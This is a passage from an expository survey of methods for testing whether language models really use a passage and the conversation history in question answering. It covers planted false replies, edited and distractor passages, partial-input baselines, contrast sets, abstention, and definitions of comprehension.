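A model that gives its old answer for a new clip could be copying its earlier reply, or it could be using the old clip again. Sun and colleagues tested this on three other models by replacing the earlier answer with neutral text. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 44.6%, and MiniCPM-o 4.5's stayed at 28%. Repeating the question and its options next to the new clip raised both models' accuracy above 97%. Copying therefore can't fully explain the errors, and the models seem to have had trouble applying an old question to new evidence even when they could recall the question. Qwen3-Omni could recall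 the earlier open question 96.8% of the time, but answered it correctly for the new clip only 81.8% of the time.

These percentages don't measure how often models fail in ordinary conversations. While developing the benchmark, Sun and colleagues looked for questions that models could answer directly but where the conversation made a measurable difference. Automatic systems also did the checking and scoring. The estimated loss for Qwen3-Omni on open questions fell from 17.3 points to 10.8 with a different judge and simpler scoring rules.

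The same design would work with text. After the bakery passage and the question "Who opened the bakery?", a user could supply a passage about a café and ask, "And this one?" The second question makes sense only given the first, but repeating the answer "Nora" would be right only if she also opened the café.

### Planting a false reply

A more direct way to test whether a model relies on its earlier replies is to put a false one in the conversation. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) describes such a test for maths problems. The model first sees the complete problem, then a reply attributed to it that contains a wrong number and a statement that it has checked the calculation. Finally, the user asks for the answer. The model has all the information it needs to reject the planted number.

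In a test with a passage, the final question should have an answer that doesn't depend on the planted reply. "Who else?" is unsuitable because its correct answer can change if the previous reply is false. In the bakery example, the user could ask "When did Nora open the bakery?" and later "How old was the bakery in 2015?" The passage gives 2011, so the correct answer is four years. A model that relies on a planted reply of "2013" will get two. It can't copy "two" from that reply, so this version tests whether the error spreads to a new answer.

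Several versions are necessary to interpret a mistake:

| Earlier in the conversation | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The model's reply is "2011". | Checks that the model can do the task in a conversation. |
| The model's reply is "2013". | Tests whether it builds on a false reply. |
| The model's reply is "Acknowledged", and the user says that it was 2013. | Tests whether it would accept the same claim from anyone. |
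| The model's reply is "Acknowledged". | Tests whether it can manage without an earlier answer. |

If the model answers "two" only in the second version, it gives special weight to its own replies. If it also answers "two" in the third, it may just accept the most recent statement in the conversation. The instructions should state that the passage is the authority, since a user who says "2013" might be offering a correction.

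A false reply can also distract a model without misleading it about the facts in question. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of long answers to factual questions, accounts for this by using one version of the previous turn with correct information unrelated to the final question and another with errors. Models also gave better final answers after a history of correct answers than with no history, so a conversation in the prompt doesn't by itself make answers worse.

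The tester also needs to know what the model would answer in a new conversation. *Not One Belief* (2026) studied 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, got wrong and still got wrong when it had to answer again. The model also got all 81 wrong when asked in a new chat, so the repeated errors don't show that it was stuck on its first reply. Supplying the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

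The researchers chose these questions because the errors persisted, so the result doesn't show how common such errors are. The model also had no passage to consult, and it probably lacked the facts or had learned false ones in training. With a passage, a repeated mistake could come from the earlier reply, from misreading the text or from something the model learned in training. Only a mistake caused by the earlier reply would disappear in a new conversation.

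## Tests of whether the passage was used

Planting a false reply shows whether a model relies on the conversation history. To test whether it relies on the passage, one has to edit the passage and check whether the answers change as they should. Most methods of doing this come from work on single questions, and each fails to detect some models that don't use the passage properly. A test set for conversations therefore has to combine several of these methods and vary the history as well.

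### Removing the passage or the question

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, measured how well models do on popular datasets without the question or without the passage, which papers at the time often left out. To remove the question, they kept each passage with its answer but paired it with a random question. To remove the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them, so that the model still had something to select. These are some of their results:

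| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| CNN news articles (accuracy) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What (accuracy) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs (accuracy) | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |

Who-did-What asks for a missing name and offers about 3.5 candidates per question, so random guessing would score roughly 30%. The model scored 52.2% without a meaningful question. On questions that asked for a missing verb and came with a 20-sentence story, the model did better without the story than with it.

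SQuAD does well on this test, but the test can't detect shortcuts that need both the passage and the question. A model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question will fail if either is missing, as a careful reader would. Low scores without the passage or the question therefore show that a model needs both, but not how it uses them.

The test is easier to run on language models, because the tester can leave out the passage without retraining anything. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about long United Nations reports. Across 12 models, including GPT-5, average accuracy fell from 73% with the report to 31% without it. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the 31% must come from guessing (with four options, guessing would get 25%).

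The rest came partly from general knowledge. Without the report, the models correctly gave 2030 as the deadline for the malaria targets, but they failed when the answer was specific to the document. For example, they also chose 2030 as the start of an initiative on strategic guidance, which began in 2016 according to the report.

### Answers recalled from training data

A language model's training data may also include the test itself. CoQA and QuAC have been public since 2018, and QuAC's passages come from Wikipedia. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of training text for benchmark questions. Most matches contained both the question and the correct answer, which a model could memorise. Others contained the answer in different words, or only the question.

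Larger models recall more from training. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested small language models whose training text is public, so researchers could look up what each was trained on. Adding a passage multiplied accuracy on SQuAD by 4.4 for the smallest model but only 2.6 for the largest, which answered more of the questions correctly without it.

The wording of the prompt can hide this knowledge. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four OLMo models answered correctly without the passage 2% to 6% of the time on SQuAD, 36% to 61% on the yes/no questions of BoolQ, and 52% to 56% on SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD. The prompt told the models to reply "unanswerable" if a question had no answer. A model that does this whenever it lacks a passage will be right on every unanswerable question, so the SQuAD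 2.0 rate doesn't mean that the models had memorised half the dataset.

The same instruction may have lowered the scores on ordinary SQuAD, where "unanswerable" is always wrong. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), an ordinary model with three billion parameters scored 39.7% on SQuAD without passages, far above the 5.8% scored by a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model. Differences in training and scoring could also explain the gap. But a low score doesn't rule out recall, because a model that doesn't answer from memory when it has no passage may still do so when it has one.

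*Knowledgeless Language Models* also describes a way to suppress recall. Training the three-billion-parameter model on text with anonymised names lowered its no-passage score from 39.7% to 1.9%. The method is useful for research but not for testing an existing model.

*ConSens* (2025) gives a finer measure by comparing probabilities instead of answers. It computes how likely a model's answer is with the passage and without it. If the answer is much more likely with the passage, the model probably relied on it. The measure is less informative when the model could have answered from memory but also used the passage, because the answer is then likely either way.

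Testers can also look for memorised text directly. A contamination quiz shows a model an original text from a benchmark among altered copies and asks it to pick the original. With four options, a score well above 25% suggests memorisation. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), GPT-6 Luna took such a quiz on 200 descriptions of places and picked the original 26.1% of the time, compared with 26.0% on an unpublished control set. Another model scored 28.6% on the published texts and 30.6% on the control. The slight preference for originals must come from their style, and without the control set it would have looked like contamination.

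### Editing the fact that decides the answer

If a tester changes the fact that decides the answer, a model that uses the passage should change its answer to match. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a dataset's makers do this by hand. They make small edits to the passage or question in test examples, usually changing the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form a "contrast set".

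One of their passages is about a secret agent, Matt Helm, assigned "to stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets". The question is who is armed with spy gadgets, and the answer is Helm. Changing the ending to "even though he is armed with spy gadgets" makes the answer Tung-Tze. Both names stay where they were, so a model can't answer both versions correctly by choosing the same name or the same place in the text.

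| Dataset | Original questions | Edited questions | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Quoref (F1) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9% |
| BoolQ (accuracy) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0% |

The last column is the percentage of contrast sets on which the model got every version right, including the original. This is a strict measure, since a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each of three versions right would get all three right only 51% of the time.

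The edits also made some questions harder for people. On Quoref, the dataset with the Helm example, human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, so some of the model's 15.1-point drop may not be due to poor comprehension. Most edits took experts one to three minutes.

An easier edit is to replace the answer with another name. In the bakery passage, a tester could change "Samuel" to "Rosa" and ask "Who else?" again. A careful reader now answers "Rosa", but so does a system that takes the next name after "Priya" or one that excludes the names already used. Name swaps can detect a model that answers from memory, but they miss the shortcuts that models learned on CoQA and QuAC. Detecting those shortcuts requires an edit that changes who did what, as in the Helm example.

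Name swaps became the standard test for what researchers call knowledge conflicts, in which the passage contradicts what a model learned in training. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) measures them with the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

On questions like those in its training data, the model in that study kept the original answer more often when that answer was a number or date than when it was a name. When a name replaced a number, the model still gave the original number at least 83% of the time. This is partly reasonable, because a passage with a person's name in place of a date no longer makes sense.

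The ratio ignores answers that are neither the original nor the substitute. If a model gives the original answer to 5 questions, the substitute to 15 and something else to 80, its ratio is 25%, which looks respectable even though the model followed the passage on only 15 questions in 100. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) also points out that a low ratio may just mean that the model never knew the original answer, so there was no conflict between its prior knowledge and the passage.

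A swap can also make a question easier. *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*, by Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci, gives an example from CoQA, a children's story in which cereal wins a race in a bowl of milk. When asked who is a good swimmer, BERT chose a person named at the start of the story. When the researchers replaced "cereal" with "Mark", BERT changed its answer to "Mark", apparently because a "who" question calls for a person.

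### Newer tests with edited passages

Language models still tend to do worse when a passage contradicts what they learned in training. *Task Matters* (2025) found this in every model tested, even when the instructions were to ignore its own beliefs and rely only on the passage.

The most carefully controlled of the newer tests changes whole documents. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. Every introduction also has ten fictitious versions, with invented people, places, dates and numbers. The questions require the same reasoning in the real and fictitious versions.

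All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents when the question required reasoning and its answer had changed. A seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model had the largest loss on any type of question, at 15.7 points. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points on reasoning questions whose answers had changed and 3.3 on those whose answers had not.

That difference doesn't seem to come mainly from models recalling answers from training. A recalled answer would still be right when the edit hadn't changed it, but when models failed on a fictitious document, they rarely gave the real-world answer. Knowing the topic seems to help less directly, for example by making it easier to keep track of the people and dates. Invented names may also be harder to process because they are unusual.

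The measured size of the effect can depend on the scoring method. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had language models write text from structured facts, some of them false. False facts lowered the ratings by only 0.05 on a five-point scale when Kimi K3 was the judge, and by three to four times as much when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was. Kimi K3's ratings agreed better with human ratings, so the smaller figure is more credible.

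A model can also follow a passage too readily. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave models a false premise and questions that required combining it with what they already knew. Some models ignored the premise, and others relied on it so heavily that they failed to use relevant knowledge. *Accept or Repair* (2026) tests a method for making models follow edited passages. For a similar reason, it averages the scores on edited passages with those on ordinary ones.

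Finally, a model might recognise that someone has edited the passage. *CONDAQA* (2022), a dataset of passages edited to test negation, checks for this by training BERT to tell the edited passages from the originals. BERT had some success when the edit removed a negation, but almost none when the edit was a paraphrase or changed what the negation applied to.

### Inserting a misleading sentence

Edits to the deciding fact test whether an answer changes when it should. Inserting a misleading sentence tests whether it stays the same when it should. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote such sentences for SQuAD in four steps. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", with the answer "Prague", these were:

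1. Change the question so that it asks about something else, such as where Tadakatsu moved in 1881.
2. Choose a false answer of the same type, such as Chicago.
3. Turn the two into a statement: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that answers the original question.

Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but didn't answer it. Across 16 models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence.

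This version of the test used several sentences for each question and scored only the worst answer. That also picks up ordinary mistakes, and people's scores fell from 92.6 to 79.5. With a single sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2, but BiDAF's score still fell from 75.5 to 45.7.

Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF on passages with inserted sentences. Its score under the original attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4, but it scored only 39.2 when they used different false answers and put the sentence at the beginning of the passage. BiDAF had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers. A distractor test should therefore vary both the position and the wording of the inserted sentence. Adding text at the end of the passage is also a poor test of whether a model looks near the previous answer, where the repeat attack puts its extra text.

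Levy, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2023), in *Guiding LLM to Fool Itself*, used GPT-4 to edit the passages. It added distracting sentences, moved words that also appear in the question farther from the answer, and reworded the text around the answer to share fewer words with the question. At each step, the researchers kept the version that most misled GPT-3.5. They checked the edited passages by hand and discarded the 110 of 600 that no longer supported the original answer.

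| Passages from SQuAD | GPT-4's F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4 |
| Rewritten without any attempt to trigger a shortcut | 79.2 |
| Edited to trigger shortcuts | 69.8 |

Ordinary rewriting accounts for 8.2 of the 17.6 points that GPT-4 lost, so without this control almost half of the loss would have looked like shortcut use. The remaining 9.4 points may also partly reflect how the edits were chosen, because they were selected for having misled GPT-3.5, whose own score fell from 80.5 to 44.0.

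Models trained for conversational question answering are also sensitive to changes that should make no difference. *Can Question Rewriting Help Conversational Question Answering?* (2022) slightly altered CoQA and QuAC and found that the models were less robust to most of the alterations than sentiment classifiers for reviews. Any test that edits a passage therefore needs a control edit that should not affect the answer.

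GPT-4 is now an old model. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), larger Qwen3 models generally lost less performance to irrelevant material than smaller ones, but the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did almost equally well. Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem, at least up to 32 billion parameters.

A model that ignores the passage and answers from memory will pass any distractor test. If it learned in training that Tesla moved to Prague, a distractor sentence about Tadakatsu will not change its answer. The same model would fail if the tester changed "Prague" to "Vienna" in the passage, so a test set needs both added distractors and changed answers.

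### Deleting the supporting sentence

A tester can also delete the sentence that contains the answer and check whether the model declines to answer. If the bakery passage keeps "Two people helped on the first day" but loses the sentence about the till and the trays, nothing in it shows who helped. A model that answers "Tom" has probably picked a name that looked suitable.

Many tests of whether a model recognizes missing information, such as SQuAD 2.0, use questions written to be unanswerable. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) instead pairs a solvable language puzzle with a copy that lacks one example needed to solve it. A model passes only if it solves the complete version and declines to solve the other. This catches both models that always answer and models that decline too often.

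Large collections of tests can provide a similar safeguard by mixing both kinds of question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including ones with missing information, false premises and unknown answers. Among 20 leading models of the time, larger models were little better at declining to answer, and extra training for reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average.

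*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used 8,220 questions from this collection, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. A model that declined every question would have 44.7% overall accuracy, so answerable and unanswerable questions need separate scores.

A model may also refuse because it is cautious in general or is continuing a pattern from earlier in the conversation, rather than because it noticed the missing sentence. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) kept the final question fixed and varied the questions before it, in conversations of up to nine turns. When some or all of the earlier questions were answerable, GPT-4o-mini declined less often as the conversation grew. When all of them were unanswerable, its rate of declining stayed about the same or rose slightly. So the results of a test for passage use can depend on the earlier conversation.

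### Crossing the passage with the history

To separate the influence of the passage from that of the conversation history, a tester can combine three versions of the passage with four versions of the history. The passage can be left unchanged, edited or removed. The history can be left unchanged, falsified, removed or made neutral by replacing each reply with "Acknowledged". This gives twelve conditions for each question.

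The planted-reply test fits this design: the user asks when Nora opened the bakery and later asks "How old was it in 2015?" The original passage gives 2011, the edited one gives 2012, and the falsified reply is "2013". The table shows what each source would lead the model to answer:

| | Original reply: "2011" | Neutral reply | Falsified reply: "2013" | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original passage: 2011** | Four years | Four years | Passage: four. History: two. | Four years |
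| **Edited passage: 2012** | Passage: three. History: four. | Three years | Passage: three. History: two. | Three years |
| **No passage** | History: four | No answer available | History: two | No answer available |

When the edited passage appears with the falsified reply, each possible source leads to a different answer. A model that answers "three" has followed the passage, and one that answers "two" has followed the history. "Four" appears in neither, so it suggests that the model recalled the original fact or guessed. A model couldn't have memorised the age of an invented bakery, but it could have memorised a fact from a Wikipedia passage.

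The conditions without a passage help identify recall. If a model gives the original answer with no passage and a neutral history, it didn't need the passage. If it gives that answer without the passage only when the history includes the original reply, the reply revealed the answer.

In the terms of *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the edited passage creates a conflict between the input and the model's memory, and the falsified reply creates a conflict between two parts of the input. A model could handle one kind of conflict well and the other badly, so a test should measure the two separately.

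**Passage-following** is how often the model switches to the edited passage's answer, as a fraction of the questions it answered correctly with the original passage. The conversation history is neutral throughout, so that an earlier reply can't contradict the edit.

**History-following** is how often the model switches from the correct answer to the one implied by the falsified reply, as a fraction of the questions it answered correctly with the original reply. Both conditions use the original passage.

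A model that relies on the passage should score close to 100% on passage-following and close to 0% on history-following. The two figures don't have to add up to 100%, because they come from different conditions and a model can also switch to an answer that neither source supports.

### An invented example with 200 questions

In an invented example, a tester runs two models on 200 questions, each about a different passage. Both get 160 right with the original passage and history, so an ordinary benchmark would rank them equally. Both also get 160 right when the history is neutral.

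| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Switches to the edited passage's answer | 144 of 160 (90%) | 88 of 160 (55%) |
| Keeps the original answer after the edit | 10 of 160 | 60 of 160 |
| Gives some other answer after the edit | 6 of 160 | 12 of 160 |
| Switches to the falsified reply's answer | 16 of 160 (10%) | 56 of 160 (35%) |

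For a share p measured on n questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

The interval for Model B's passage-following is 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 160), or 0.55 ± 0.077, which runs from 47% to 63%. Model A's runs from 85% to 95%. For history-following, the intervals are 5% to 15% for Model A and 28% to 42% for Model B. The models clearly differ on both measures. With only 20 questions instead of 160, Model B's interval for passage-following would run from 33% to 77%, which is too wide to be very useful.

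The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions share a passage, one confusing passage can cause several errors, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives. Tighidet and colleagues account for this by resampling whole documents, repeatedly drawing a random set with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the result varies.

Model B's 60 unchanged answers appear in neither the edited passage nor the neutral history, unless the tester missed a clue in the passage. If Model B also gives most of these answers without the passage, it probably learned them in training. Otherwise, the tester should check the edits for missed clues.

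A control edit would show how much of the switching is just instability. In the bakery passage, the tester could change "By noon the shelves were empty" to "By one o'clock the shelves were empty" and count how often the answer about the bakery's age changes. The tester could also insert or delete a sentence, but these two edits need separate scores because the model should keep its answer after the insertion and decline to answer after the deletion.

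### Keeping follow-up questions meaningful

Editing the passage can change what a later question means or make it meaningless. If the tester replaces "Her brother Tom lent her the money" with "She used her own savings", the question "Who lent her the money?" has a false premise. A model that points this out is reading correctly, but the scorer may mark its answer wrong.

The first precaution is to write a standalone version of every question, such as "How old was Nora's bakery in 2015?" If the standalone version still makes sense with the edited passage and has exactly one correct answer, the follow-up is probably safe to use too. Vakulenko, Longpre and colleagues (2020) similarly used rewritten questions in *A Wrong Answer or a Wrong Question?* to examine how a question's wording affects the answer a system selects.

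The tester also needs the standalone version when the history is missing, because "How old was it in 2015?" would then be meaningless. But this changes both the question and the history, so the tester should also ask the standalone version with the original history. If the model answers correctly with the history but not without it, the new wording didn't cause the error.

The falsified reply mustn't change the correct answer, so questions like "Who else?" can't be used. "How old was it in 2015?" works because the earlier question still shows what "it" refers to, whatever year the reply gives.

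The edited passage also has to stay internally consistent. If an edit adds a third helper, "Two people helped" has to change too. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses a language model to edit passages, with instructions to change as little as possible while updating any words that depend grammatically on the old answer. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each document so that the parts still add up to the total, events stay in the same order and lifespans remain realistic.

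An inserted sentence can change what a later pronoun refers to. Suppose the tester adds "Clara opened a café in York in 2013" after the first sentence of the bakery passage. The next sentence begins "Her brother Tom", so Tom now appears to be Clara's brother. Jia and Liang put their sentences at the end of the passage partly to avoid this. A tester who needs a distractor in the middle can replace the next pronoun with a name.

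The last check is to have people answer the questions in the edited conversations without seeing the expected answers, and to drop any questions they disagree on. This takes time. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft their questions and answers, but people had to correct almost half of them, and annotation took about two hours per document.

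## What a passed or failed test shows about comprehension

In the invented example with 200 questions, Model A switched to the edited passage's answer 90% of the time and Model B 55%. This may mean that Model A comprehends the passages and Model B often doesn't, but that depends on what other explanations the tests have ruled out and on what comprehension means.

Much of the research on this kind of inference uses a simpler task, natural language inference. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

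### Scores without part of the input

In many natural language inference (NLI) datasets, the hypothesis alone often gives away the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI, whose premises come from photo captions. A model trained on only the hypotheses chose the right label 70% of the time, and one trained on both sentences chose it 91% of the time. Researchers had often taken such results as a sign that models trained on both sentences also rely on the hypothesis alone. Srikanth and Rudinger object that these are two different models. A person who had to learn the task without premises would have to rely on the giveaways, but might learn it properly if given both sentences.

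To test the ordinary model, they picked examples that a simpler model had got right, usually without the premise, and edited the premise or its equivalent to change the correct label. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is walking an ox in a green field in the original premise and sitting on an ox in the Sahara in the edited one. A model that didn't use the premise would give the same label both times.

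Across 600 edited examples, the ordinary model was right at least 75% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of change. For the eighth, changing "neutral" to "entailment", it was right 42% of the time. One author made the edits and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement was 0.78 on one half of the examples and 0.76 on the other, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model had mostly learned to use the premise, although it could have done fairly well on the data without it.

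Instead of making edits by hand, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, gave each question a passage from another example, chosen at random, and counted how often the model changed its answer. The input still looks normal after the swap, and the right response is almost always "no answer". Deleting the passage would be simpler, but a model trained with passages might respond oddly just because one is missing.

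On SQuAD 2.0, the twelve models tested changed their answers at least 97% of the time, but on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, they did so only 47% to 82% of the time. Yet the reading comprehension datasets in the study had stronger shortcuts, judging by how well models did with only part of the input. The strength of a shortcut in the data is therefore a poor guide to how much a model uses it. Accuracy is also a poor guide. When GPT-3 got more worked examples in its prompt, its accuracy on MNLI rose, but the rate at which it changed its label after a swap fell from 93% to 62%.

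Removing part of the input also can't reveal shortcuts that need both parts, such as word overlap on SQuAD. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset that hides the label in two code words, one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Neither word reveals the label by itself, so a model that sees one sentence can only guess, while a model that sees both can score 100% by learning nine pairs of code words.

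A milder version appears in SNLI. A model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, which removed 15% of the errors. For example, the word "camera" helped the model label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in the training captions smile at cameras. This is a sensible guess about photographs, but the model made it without the part of the premise that described what the boy was doing.

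Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the swap test has a similar limitation. A model that relies on word overlap will pass it, because a random passage seldom shares many words with the question.

### Drops after an edit

A score can fall after an edit because the edit disabled a shortcut, made the input unfamiliar, or made the question harder. The way a tester removes words can also affect the score. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared several methods of removing the same words. On a set of film reviews, BERT scored up to 10 points lower with zeros in place of the words than with its own symbol for a hidden word. Training a model on inputs with words removed made the problem much smaller.

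The best control is a comparable model that cannot use the shortcut, such as the models trained without position marks in the repeat attack. The tester can then calculate

extra loss = loss of the tested model − loss of the control model.

This isn't possible for a commercial language model that the tester can't retrain. The tester can instead make a control edit that disturbs the text about as much but leaves the shortcut working.

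A control edit must not change the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes using a language model to check whether the edited text still entails the original. This check can miss an edit that changes the answer. Suppose an edit to the bakery passage adds that Nora opened a second bakery in York. The edited text still entails everything in the original, but "Where did she open a bakery?" now has two answers. Also checking whether the original entails the edited text would catch this, but it would reject harmless additions too.

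Another approach is to train the model briefly on edited examples and see whether it recovers. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tried this with an existing test that lowers the scores of natural language inference models by adding the phrase "and true is true" to hypotheses. For one model, training on 100 such examples recovered over 90% of the lost performance without hurting its ordinary score, so the phrase had mostly exposed a gap in the training data. Training on misspelled examples did little to fix the weakness with misspellings.

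A model can also recover by learning a new shortcut. On Jia and Liang's passages, BiDAF closed about 60% of the gap after training on 400 examples, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell. It had probably learned to ignore the last sentence, as in Jia and Liang's own experiment. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in a test of arithmetic, where three simple rules scored over 80%. Testers who use this method should therefore use different edits for training and testing.

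### The right information, used in the right way

Even a well-controlled test rules out only the shortcuts it was designed to detect. Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, try to define what a system would have to do beyond avoiding a list of known shortcuts. On their account, a system has human-level competence at a task if it meets three conditions:

1. It performs the task correctly.
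2. It relies mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant.
3. It keeps doing so when the inputs change in ways that wouldn't trouble a competent person.

The second condition allows a system to use a pattern that nobody had noticed, as long as experts would accept it as relevant once they knew about it, so the system doesn't have to work as people do. Ray Choudhury and colleagues consider "reading comprehension" an arguably misleading term for what current systems do, and prefer to ask whether a system uses valid strategies for finding and combining information.

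They applied the account to two skills. One was coreference, or working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. In one passage, the composer Górecki says that he had an aunt in Auschwitz, and the question asks for the surname of the person with the aunt. In the edited passage, a nephew called Mike Wazowski has the aunt instead. As in the Matt Helm example, a model that always chooses the same name can't get both versions right. The researchers wrote 100 such edits by hand.

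The other skill was comparison, as in "Which film came out earlier?" Here they replaced the comparing word with its opposite, first with words that also occurred in the training questions and then with words that didn't. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Coreference, original | Coreference, edited | Comparison, original | Opposite word, familiar | Opposite word, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
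| RoBERTa-large | 92.0 | 70.7 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 50.8 | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 |
| BERT-base | 82.5 | 39.2 | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 |

When the questions used unfamiliar words, BERT-base did little better than random choice, which would be right about half the time because a comparison question usually names two candidates. The models had apparently learned what to do with particular words like "earlier" more than a general method of comparing. If the researchers had tested only familiar words, they would have concluded that the models could compare.

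The coreference results are harder to interpret. RoBERTa-large scored 82.1 on the whole dataset but 92.0 on the questions that the researchers later edited, so those questions were easier than average before editing. Some of the drop may come from this or from the slightly odd edited passages. Human scores on the same 100 edits would help separate these causes from poor coreference.

A failed test also doesn't show what the model did instead. Ray Choudhury and colleagues wrote simple programs that picked a likely sentence and then a name of the right type from it. The best scored 21.5 on coreference questions, far below even the smallest BERT model's 50.9. The models must have used a better method than these programs, or a mixture of several rules.

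### Deciding beforehand what a reader should know

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) start from the content of a text rather than the method of reading it. They criticize test designers for looking for difficult questions without first deciding what a reader should know. Question writers tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them, even though a system may not have grasped it.

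For stories, they propose four kinds of question, based on psychological research into what people attend to:

- **Spatial:** where people and things are throughout the story.
- **Temporal:** what happens, and in what order.
- **Causal:** how one event or state leads to another.
- **Motivational:** how beliefs, wishes and feelings lead to actions.

One of their stories is about a dog called Rover who runs outside, feels the rain, barks and runs back in. A full answer to why he ran back in has to explain why he didn't stay out. It was raining, things outside get wet in the rain, running inside would put him indoors, and most dogs would rather stay dry. The story leaves much of this unstated.

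In a pilot study, they wrote 201 multiple-choice questions about two stories from an English exam for Chinese school students. They asked for each piece of information in at least two ways. XLNet, a strong language model at the time, had scored about 82% on the exam's own questions:

| | Each question separately | All versions of a question right |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 37% | 20% |
| Random guessing | 15% | 4% |
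| People | 96% | 93% |

XLNet answered 37% of the questions correctly, so if its answers to two versions of a question were unrelated, it would get both right about 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37). If it always got both versions right or both wrong, depending on whether it knew the fact, it would get both right 37% of the time. The actual figure was 20%, which is closer to 14%, so many of its correct answers didn't reflect stable knowledge of the story. The human scores show that the questions were fair, although they come from only two people. The researchers made the wrong options tempting, for example by reusing words from the passage, so the 37% can't be compared directly with the exam score.

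Ray Choudhury and colleagues object to this approach because a system can extract the right information by the wrong process. One could reply that the wrong process becomes less likely as the questions cover more of the story in more ways. But evaluators need to test both how a system gets its answers and how much of the story it understands, because it might use a sound method on the few facts a benchmark covers and miss the rest, or answer a thorough set of questions from memory.

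The idea of listing what a reader should know is much older. In *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems it Raises* (1976), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a newspaper story for programs to try to understand. Robbers push a furniture salesman, Mr. Hug, down a lift shaft in a Brooklyn store and try to crush him with the lift, but he survives. McCarthy's questions range from where Mr. Hug lives to why the robbers left without killing him. McCarthy called the list "rather random" and wanted one covering all aspects of understanding the story. In a 1996 note, he wrote that the problems remained unsolved.

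Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss (2021), in *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?*, gave the story and 25 of the questions to six versions of GPT-3. The best version got 21 right, although five of its answers were debatable. They asked each question without the earlier ones, so the result doesn't show how well GPT-3 would follow a conversation. GPT-3 had probably not memorised the answers, since it did about as well on questions the researchers wrote themselves, and none of its longer answers matched McCarthy's word for word.

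Keeping the passage fixed made it easier to see which questions led to errors. GPT-3 almost always accepted false premises. When asked why there was an aeroplane in the furniture store, it answered that the aeroplane was a display. It also continued misleading patterns. Given that a shoe store sells shoes and a book store sells books, it answered that a "downtown Brooklyn store" sells "Brooklyn".

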